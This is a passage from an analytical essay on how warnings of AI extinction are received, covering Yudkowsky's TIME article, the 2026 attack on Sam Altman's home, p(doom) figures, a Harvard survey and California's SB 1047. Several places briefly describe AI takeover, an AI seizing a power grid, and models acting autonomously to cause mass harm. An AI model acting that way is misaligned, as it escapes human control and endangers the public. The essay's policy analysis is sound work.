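DatacenterDynamics' *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike* took its headline from Yudkowsky's TIME article. Futurism summed up the proposal as shutting everything down "by any means necessary". VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* went further and said that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that continued AI research. He had not written this, as the passage VICE quoted a few paragraphs later shows.

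VICE also made an argument that did not depend on the misreading. It said that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other country, the strike would start a war, and a full nuclear war between them would kill billions of people. Yudkowsky was asking governments to accept that danger to prevent something that might never happen, while police use of facial recognition had already put innocent Black people in jail. This repeats the charge of distraction and adds the complaint that his remedy could do more harm than the threat it was meant to prevent.

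Many of the loudest critics on social media said Yudkowsky had called for violence, and some compared him to a terrorist or the prophet of a doomsday cult. A reporter also raised the article's warning at a White House press briefing, and the press secretary laughed.

Yudkowsky answered the charge of violence on Twitter on 30 March. He wrote that all laws rest on force, because the police will jail people who break them and may shoot people who try to escape, and that a treaty may likewise lead to sanctions or war. He thought he owed readers an honest account of the force involved, so that anyone who thought a law or treaty did not justify it could say so. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. For example, he said he would not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces local planning rules, though he considers many of them wrong. He also warned that critics who treat a call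 for law as a call for violence might themselves encourage terrorism.

A day later Yudkowsky responded to the claim that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He wrote that he had not, and that he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The risk he meant was that a nuclear-armed country would retaliate after other states destroyed its data center with conventional weapons. He wanted those states to announce beforehand what they would do, because he believed that unclear threats had helped to start both world wars. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

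The article doesn't support the claim that Yudkowsky urged individuals to commit violence, since every measure he lists is for governments to take. It also contains no warning against private violence. Such a warning would have been sensible, because he had told readers that their children would die and that the industry would not stop by itself. He gave one only the next day, to a different audience.

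Yudkowsky also did not propose using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. VICE's headline is closer to his text than VICE's article is, because he did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war. He insisted that his meaning was obvious to anyone who had not been misinformed beforehand, but this seems to overstate how clearly he wrote. Some sympathetic readers apparently concluded on their own that he was proposing nuclear strikes or threats, and the phrase "some risk of nuclear exchange" leaves unclear who would fire first.

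Critics were right that Yudkowsky would have governments destroy a data center even if that meant killing people and risking a war. Anyone who doubts his account of the danger can find that position appalling without misquoting him.

### Lost credibility and new openings

The article arguably did good. It reached a large audience and prompted a question at the White House. Two months later, the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, which they probably would not have done if the article had made the subject disreputable. Yudkowsky has kept to his demand and repeated it in his 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

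Some evidence suggests that the argument itself could persuade newcomers. One supporter sent the article to four friends outside the field. One of them found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts believed it, slowing down drastically made sense. Another agreed that safeguards were needed but found the article overwrought. This is a very small and sympathetic sample, but the friends' reactions were more measured than those on Twitter.

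A loss of credibility is harder to observe, because officials who decide to ignore a group rarely announce it. Several people in the field immediately predicted such a loss, expecting the proposal to fail and to alienate people who took the safety problem seriously but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. Some who thought catastrophe was much less likely than Yudkowsky did considered it madness to risk nuclear war to prevent it. The press coverage is more direct evidence that the proposal had a downside. Yudkowsky spent the two days after his long argument about why superhuman AI would be deadly clarifying what he had not said about bombs.

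One sympathetic commentator said that he would have made the same demand for an international ban but left out the two most quoted sentences. Comparing reactions to the two versions would come close to testing the message explanation, because the wording would change while the demand stayed the same. Nobody ran that test, but it is possible to guess part of the result. Headline writers would have lost their most striking quotation. A worldwide ban would still have been a radical demand, and interviewers would soon have asked what should happen to countries that ignored it. Yudkowsky would then have had to evade the question or give much the same answer, though to a smaller audience.

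The charge of encouraging violence is also older than the sentence about airstrikes. In February 2023, more than a month before the article, Yudkowsky was already complaining of a campaign to portray AI safety researchers as advocates of violence. Some critics said that people who believed AI would cause extinction would end up getting someone killed, and also that these people could not really believe it, or they would already have turned to violence. No choice of words could have satisfied both objections. The article made an existing accusation easier to repeat and believe, because critics could now attach a real quotation to it.

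Any number for the article's net effect would be overconfident, because its benefits and harms are hard to separate. The airstrike sentence may itself have drawn many readers to the article. The gains and losses probably went to different people. Everyone who worked on AI risk benefited from the attention, while those trying to persuade officials to adopt modest rules had to explain that they were not calling for airstrikes.

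### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire at the gate and injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026). San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins added state charges, including attempted murder and attempted arson. She called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" in Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The authorities were treating it as domestic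 terrorism, and he could face life in prison, according to *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* (Henrys, 2026).

Most of what the public knows about his beliefs comes from a document that officials say he was carrying. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes the criminal complaint, which says the document discussed the risk AI poses to humanity and "our impending extinction". The document also called for crimes against AI executives and investors, Henrys reported, and its author wrote that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to ask others to kill. Prosecutors say it listed executives' names and addresses. If he wrote these passages, they leave little doubt that he connected the attack with extinction. They also contradict Yudkowsky's proposal, which relied on governments and ruled out unlawful force.

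Moreno-Gama's state of mind is in dispute. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quoted an FBI official who called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty, and his public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. At a hearing on 8 July 2026, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to receive treatment instead of standing trial, but the defence was not seeking it at that point. No court had yet ruled on the prosecutors' account or the defence's, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the judge had set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

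Two days after the attack, two people allegedly fired a gun near Altman's home. Police released the initial suspects and continued to investigate. No motive for the gunfire has been established, so it cannot support any conclusion about extinction warnings, although some accounts describe the two incidents as a wave of violence against AI leaders.

### Who blamed the "doomers"

Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) described the suspect as a 20-year-old "AI doomer". People also call researchers, protesters and anyone else with a gloomy view of AI "doomers", so readers could easily assume he was typical of them.

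Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, discussed the attack with the San Francisco Standard within a week. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said, adding that spreading such ideas has consequences. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire*, which relayed the interview, reported that Lehane divided people into those who expect AI to bring abundance and "doomers" with a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted the industry to explain much better how AI would benefit people and their families.

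A colleague's home had just been attacked, and Lehane had good reason to be alarmed. He also represents OpenAI in disputes over regulation, where many of the people he would call doomers are his opponents. The way he divides the debate leaves no place for someone who likes much of what AI can do and also wants binding safety rules. His remarks fit the stakes explanation in that they turn a crime into a reason to distrust a whole group of critics. They are equally consistent with a sincere belief that the warnings had become dangerous, and an interview cannot show which motive mattered more to him.

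Altman's response was less one-sided. In a blog post, he wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He mentioned an "incendiary article" about himself, which SFist took to be a recent New Yorker profile rather than anything on extinction. He asked for calmer rhetoric, but also said that fear of AI was justified and that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern about very high stakes.

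PauseAI, a campaign group that wants an international halt to the most powerful AI systems, had to answer more directly because the suspect had used its online forum. The group told the authorities that he was not a member and had posted on the forum several times two years earlier, according to an Associated Press report that SFist relayed. It banned him after the attack and said that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for", according to Artvoice's *Daniel Moreno-Gama Was Arrested Outside OpenAI With Kerosene And A Hit List* (2026). Another group, Stop the AI Race, had recently demonstrated peacefully outside the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic.

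Leicht had warned that opponents could blame a whole movement for any supporter's misstep. In this case, they could do so with someone who, according to PauseAI, had never joined. A campaign has little control over who uses its open forum, and people could still read its material if it had no forum.

### Whether apocalyptic language raises the risk of violence

Abrams (2026) makes the argument in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, but without Lehane's stake in the outcome. Abrams reasons that people who think the end of the world is near will tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts that might prevent it. Ordinary moral rules may also seem less binding to people who think everyone is about to die. Before the attack, Moreno-Gama told the makers of the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI would probably end the human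 race, and Abrams argues that this belief later led him to act.

Abrams compares him with several earlier cases. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", justified almost twenty years of bombings by the disaster he thought technology would bring. The leader of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, came out of the Rationalist community, became convinced that AI threatened humanity, and accepted violence as a way to stop it. Abrams adds that this person does not represent the community. The Islamic State has used prophecies of the last days to excuse its brutality and give recruits a sense of urgency, and some white supremacists attack infrastructure to bring about the collapse they foresee.

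These cases support the limited conclusion that people prepared to use violence can treat a coming catastrophe as both an excuse and a deadline, and that extinction from AI can serve this purpose as well as any other catastrophe. But Abrams chose the cases because they ended in violence, so they can't show whether apocalyptic language makes violence more likely. That would require comparing the rate of violence among people who heard such language with the rate among similar people who did not, and the essay includes no such comparison.

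In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said they believed "we are living in the end times". That is roughly a hundred million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone, so the belief cannot by itself explain what one person did.

The same arithmetic also limits what campaigners can claim. If a hundred million people held a belief and it moved one in ten million of them to violence, there would be ten attackers. No survey could detect an effect that small, but it would still be serious for the victims. So neither a single attack nor the peacefulness of nearly everyone who hears extinction warnings is enough to establish whether the warnings are dangerous.

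This suspect is also a poor test case. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer maintains, then without the fear of AI he might have acted on another fear, or he might equally have harmed nobody. He had other influences too. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that he had written of "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare, an American health insurer. No one had been warning that health insurance would cause human extinction, so anger at wealthy executives can apparently lead to violence without such warnings. That danger would remain if AI safety advocates talked about lost jobs or harm to children instead of extinction.

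It may matter more whether a warning leaves people with something lawful to do. In his clarification of 31 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan and that he expected everyone to die. Someone who accepts both statements has one less reason to obey the law. Campaign groups can offer frightened people petitions, meetings and marches, which is an argument for having such groups. If the charges are true, this did not stop the suspect, who had found PauseAI two years earlier.

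AI company executives have used the same language for longer than most of the campaigners. Gizmodo quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us", and he signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Abrams quotes Elon Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization", and puts industry leaders first among those who created the apocalyptic story. The suspect who allegedly attacked Altman's house could have learned to fear extinction from Altman himself.

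Gizmodo concludes that the executives were the doomers, at least while it suited them, and that their warnings were partly a sales tactic. This is a fair reply to Lehane, who blamed the conversation without mentioning his employer's part in it. But it does not refute the claim that such language raises the risk of violence, and if the claim is true, executives share the responsibility. The two groups also draw different conclusions in their warnings. Altman has usually given reasons why his company should build the technology, whereas Yudkowsky tells people that nobody can build it safely with current methods. Yudkowsky's message makes executives look far more culpable, even if both men use the word "extinction".

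Abrams wants industry leaders to remain open about the risks and to speak from "facts and not fear". Someone who exaggerates can easily follow that advice, but it is of little help to someone who has studied the subject and honestly concluded that everyone may die, because that person believes the frightening statement is factual. Such a speaker can still say in the same article that private violence is wrong and would not stop the development of AI. Yudkowsky condemned unlawful force within a day, but he did so on Twitter, after TIME's readers had seen the sentence about airstrikes.

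## Probability-of-doom figures as a public message

Interviewers eventually ask anyone who warns of extinction how likely it is. The usual answer is a percentage, known as a p(doom), which looks more exact than a word such as "probable". But the figure means little until the speaker says what event it refers to, when it might happen and how hard they assume people will try to prevent it.

### What a single figure leaves open

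"Doom" can mean that everyone dies, that most people die, or that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Some speakers include disasters that people cause by misusing AI, while others count only disasters caused by AI acting against its makers' wishes. The period an estimate covers may be ten years, a century or all of time. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) adds that some people assume someone will build AI smarter than humans, while others allow for the chance that nobody will.

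These differences can make people who agree appear to disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben both see an 80% chance that somebody will build superhuman AI this century, and a 20% chance that it will happen within ten years. They see a 50% chance that governments will have effective controls in place by the time it arrives. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% with controls and 50% without them. They expect half of all catastrophes to kill everyone and the other half to leave people alive but powerless. They think these odds are the same whether the AI arrives early or late.

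| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if somebody builds the AI without controls | assumed | 50% |
| Catastrophe, if somebody builds the AI | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% | 30% |
| Catastrophe this century | 0.8 × 30% | 24% |
| Extinction this century | 0.5 × 24% | 12% |
| Extinction within ten years | 0.2 × 30% × 0.5 | 3% |

An interviewer now asks both for their p(doom). Ana says 50%, thinking of what happens if nobody imposes controls. Ben says 12%, thinking of the chance that AI kills everyone this century. Listeners would put them in different camps, though they agree about everything. Both think controls would cut the chance of a catastrophe this century from 40% to 8%, but a legislator couldn't learn that from either answer.

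Two people can also give the same figure while expecting very different outcomes. One of King's readers describes a man who says 5% because he is counting only extinction. He thinks there is a 95% chance that people will lose control of their future, and accepts this as a trade-off for building AI. Someone else might say 5% because they expect nothing very bad to happen.

In the spring of 2023, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time at 46%. On a podcast that spring, Futurism reported, he spoke of a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. A newspaper headline at about the same time put his estimate of the chance of "doom" at 50%. The figures are compatible because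 they answer different questions and he regarded them as rough guesses that changed from day to day.

Christiano also guessed that the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if nobody made any policy effort to prevent it, but he wasn't sure what "no effort" would mean. Companies want their products to obey customers, so they will do some safety work whatever the law says. Climate scientists, by contrast, can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. An estimate that does allow for people's efforts should fall when a warning works, so a successful warning may later look exaggerated.

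### From private shorthand to the Senate

The programmer Tim Tyler apparently coined the term "p(doom)" in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, the main online forum of the Rationalists. It remained shorthand among people who already knew the arguments until 2023, when journalists began asking well-known researchers for a number. The answers ranged from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

| Person | Date | Figure | Event |
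|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2023 | 99% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", including through human misuse |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity |

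In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that his own reasoning led him to a probability of doom above 50%, but that his estimate all things considered was 10–20%. A journalist could accurately quote either figure.

Most of the prominent people who issue warnings give higher figures than surveys do. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, though the 5% is often quoted as the chance of extinction. Another version of the question asked only about the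 next 100 years. The median was again 5% and the mean was 14.4%, so either researchers expect most of the danger to fall within 100 years or they pay little attention to dates.

Forecasters with good records on other subjects are less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", chosen for their skill at prediction.

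On 6 December 2023, Schumer asked everyone at the Senate forum on long-term risk for their probability of doom, according to people in the room who spoke to Axios for *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One participant called it "kind of surreal". Answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't reveal his own figure. The guests included MIRI's chief executive and a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023).

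In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer had promised to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms", and his prepared text doesn't mention p(doom). Another participant, Omaar, in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims. Schumer said afterwards that some people were less alarmed than he had expected. Two weeks later, Axios' *AI insight forums in review* (2023) said it was still unclear whether regulators were siding with those who warned of extinction or those who wanted to focus on nearer harms.

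### Whether the numbers are sound

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify such a figure to a sceptic only by appealing to personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction from AI. Researchers have tried to use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution instead, and Narayanan and Kapoor think neither reveals anything about whether people will lose control of superhuman AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

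A good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. Having a 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster from their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures assume that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still more than anyone is likely to answer.

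They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a number that nobody can explain to those the restrictions would hurt, such as companies that rely on openly released models. They don't object to forecasting as research. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

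One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it may be high, and governments should also check that their policies would help in that case. The pair put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, yet they also assert that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement of probability. When Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than an optimist's figure should be, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

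A government that lets AI laboratories carry on is judging the danger small enough to accept, even if its officials refuse to give a number. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that explicit probabilities let others track who is usually right about AI. This works best for forecasts about the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour. It can't work for a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to score it.

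The critics seem right that the difference between estimates of 3% and 12% deserves little trust, but many decisions don't depend on it. An official who can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 30% still has enough reason to require safety tests, which are fairly cheap, but may not have enough reason to risk a war over a data center.

### Whether the numbers cost advocates credibility

King, who wants to reduce the risk of extinction, thinks that quoting a p(doom) puts listeners off, even when the figure is an honest summary of the speaker's beliefs. Most people find it odd to put a percentage on a unique event, and they also find the idea of extinction from AI odd, so he expects them to reject both together. He points out that campaigners persuaded the world to take climate change and nuclear war seriously without building the public argument around personal probabilities. He also thinks the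 number has become a badge of membership, which makes it easier for opponents to treat "doomers" as one group and dismiss them all when one of them argues badly.

King calls his essay "complete speculation", and it offers no measurements. One reader objected that the belief that AI may well kill everyone is far easier to attack than the habit of quoting a percentage. If that is right, advocates would gain little by dropping the number.

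Yudkowsky dislikes the practice too, although journalists often quote his own figure. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. He wants people to say how likely doom is given a particular action, or to name the least demanding policy they think would prevent extinction. He also says his 2022 essay on "death with dignity" never gave an absolute probability, whereas TIME reported that it put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. The AI researcher Neel Nanda refuses to give interviewers a number because he thinks off-the-cuff figures seem to matter more than they do.

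Defenders of asking people for their probability of doom say that words are less informative than numbers. A climate scientist and an AI researcher may mean entirely different things by a "high" risk, and some researchers who expect a catastrophe sound cheerful until someone asks them for a percentage. In a debate, Max Tegmark gave a figure of over 90%, while the policy analyst Dean Ball gave less than 0.1%. That difference largely explains why they wanted different laws, even if neither could defend his exact figure.

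Probability-of-doom figures drew ridicule again in September 2026, when AI company employees were discussing their estimates in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put his at over 10%. Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that the employees had no framework for assigning such probabilities, and compared the exercise to a late-night dormitory conversation. He still took the danger seriously and allowed that extinction might be "a very real risk", but he wanted people to consider catastrophes they could picture, such as an AI system seizing the electricity grid in the Pacific Northwest and locking everyone out.

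Marshall's reaction gives some support to the message explanation, since he mocked the way these people expressed a fear that he partly shared. It doesn't show whether the number or the extinction framing mattered more, because he objected to both. He also asked readers to think about how possible a grid takeover might be, which is a request for a rough probability.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

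Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, avoided a percentage in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title amounts to a p(doom) of nearly 100% if somebody builds superhuman AI. Readers can also see from it what would prevent the outcome, which a bare figure leaves out.

In March 2026 Soares presented the book at Harvard University. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent another 35 answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator. The audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event, and matched the before and after responses of 89 of the roughly 180 attendees.

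Kestin and Soares borrowed the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers but told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Attendees chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range. This exaggerates the change, because a median calculated this way can only jump from one midpoint to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

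| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' views shifted most, and every newcomer whose view shifted became more worried. The fall in worry among self-described experts comes from two people. If each was equally likely to become more or less worried, both would become less worried one time in four, so this is very weak evidence that expertise makes people resistant. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when the discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

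The audience was unusual from the start. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The same statement drew agreement from 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the book's "provocative title" probably attracted people interested in the subject. Attendees may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have been less impressed than those who completed both. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk.

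These limits weaken any claim about the wider public more than the finding that some attendees changed their minds. A blunt extinction message didn't repel most of the people who chose to hear it, and Harvard's science division and library were willing to host the event. But anyone the title put off would have stayed at home. To measure that effect, the organisers could have split the mailing list randomly in half, sent each half an invitation with a different title, then surveyed the people who didn't come.

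## California's SB 1047 and SB 53: changing the demand and the tone

A law on AI catastrophe has to define the danger in terms a court can apply, such as deaths and dollars, rather than as a probability of doom. State senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills that did this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. The two bills had the same author, governor and subject, but SB 53 imposed much lighter duties, so comparing them helps to show whether opponents objected to the language or to the legal requirements.

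### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. That was about ten times the computing power behind any model then in existence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a June draft. Developers of these models had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following if a covered model caused it or materially helped someone to cause it:

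- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, recklessly or with gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of similar severity.

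The bill did not say how many deaths count as "mass casualties". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Extinction was not on the list, although the third item covered part of what people mean by losing control of AI.

Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. This was the only requirement that amounted to a pause. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and anyone renting out a large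 computing cluster would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The maximum penalty for a model at the $100 million threshold would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and ten times as much for a model that cost $1 billion.

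### What the opponents objected to

Most legislators supported the bill. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported an Assembly vote of 41–9 in August. The opposition came largely from business. By June, 19 organisations had registered as outright opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and technology associations such as TechNet, as well as the California Land Title Association and the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance. Title insurers and petrol stations were probably objecting to a new form of business liability rather than to anyone's views on superintelligence.

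The Chamber of Commerce's arguments, as the Assembly committee reproduced them, concern cost and legal exposure. The Chamber called the requirements vague and perhaps technically infeasible, and complained that developers would face penalties for failing to foresee how others used their models. It wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared the bill would entrench the largest companies. Neither passage mentions extinction or the beliefs of the bill's sponsors.

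Some of these objections were sound. The draft exempted models without hazardous capabilities, but a developer had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, when there was nothing to test. The Chamber called this a catch-22. The committee agreed that the rule was confusing and removed the exemption.

The objection about open models was also serious. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can retrain it. SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for altered copies until somebody else had retrained them with a great deal of computing power. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over so much retraining. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 fragments of text. It also cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4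 on 13 trillion fragments. On those figures, someone could alter the model with about one 65-millionth of the amount of text used to train it. The final bill required only reasonable care, which is easier to show than a guarantee of safety. But a company can't take back published weights if its care turns out to be insufficient.

Investors ran the most visible campaign. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would let China take the lead in AI and launched a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm called his wish to protect Californians laudable but said the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Few of the startups that such firms fund would ever spend $100 million on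 training one model, but many build on models that larger companies release openly, so their investors had an indirect stake in the rules.

### Claims about the bill that were false

Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, organised a letter claiming that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this categorically false. The claim had some basis in the draft, which required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator objected to that clause in a separate letter to Wiener, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an executive who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The legislature later dropped the reference to perjury and kept only a signed statement.

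Opponents also said that developers would have to build a shutdown switch into models that other people download. The Assembly committee replied that a developer needed to shut down only the models it controlled, and legislators amended the definition to make this clearer. Earlier drafts were confusing enough that people could have misread them in good faith, but Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) still listed the "kill switch provision" among critics' complaints in mid-August.

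Wiener (2024) answered the two firms' letters, podcasts, social media posts and website in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He soon had to answer members of his own party too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told him in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that she rarely contacted the California legislature but felt obliged to this time. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some of her claims were factually inaccurate and that he had not heard about her concerns before her letter.

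In *Lies and deception*, Lovely describes how opponents then relied on each other. Nancy Pelosi cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and several members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI soon sent its own letter, which cited Pelosi and the other members but, in Lovely's view, made few arguments about the bill itself. Lovely is a committed critic of the industry, but if his account is right, the bill's famous opponents made fewer independent judgements than it seems.

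### How extinction entered the debate

The members of Congress who complained of "hypothetical existential risks" had some reason to connect the bill with such risks. One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that had published the extinction statement a year earlier. In its letter of support, however, the fund cited public safety, national security and "sensible guardrails", and did not mention extinction.

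The legislature's own case for SB 1047 used the extinction framing that the bill's text and its best-known sponsor had avoided. The Assembly committee opened its June analysis with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and then repeated those words to explain what the bill would guard against. It also quoted the main paragraphs of the pause letter and the whole of the extinction statement.

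The members of Congress may therefore have been responding to the committee rather than to the warnings of 2023. Either way, talk of extinction gave opponents an argument, which is the best evidence in this case for the message explanation. But opponents had many other arguments. The Chamber's complaints about liability and cost would have applied equally to a bill whose supporters feared only lesser harms, such as power cuts.

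Wiener also seems to have entered a dispute that was already under way. "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," he told Fortune (2024), which described AI safety experts on one side and leading venture capitalists on the other. People who see a bill as the other side's project may not read its definition of critical harm closely.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also thought a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

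He objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also said the bill would apply strict standards to even a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, and that could adapt as the technology changed.

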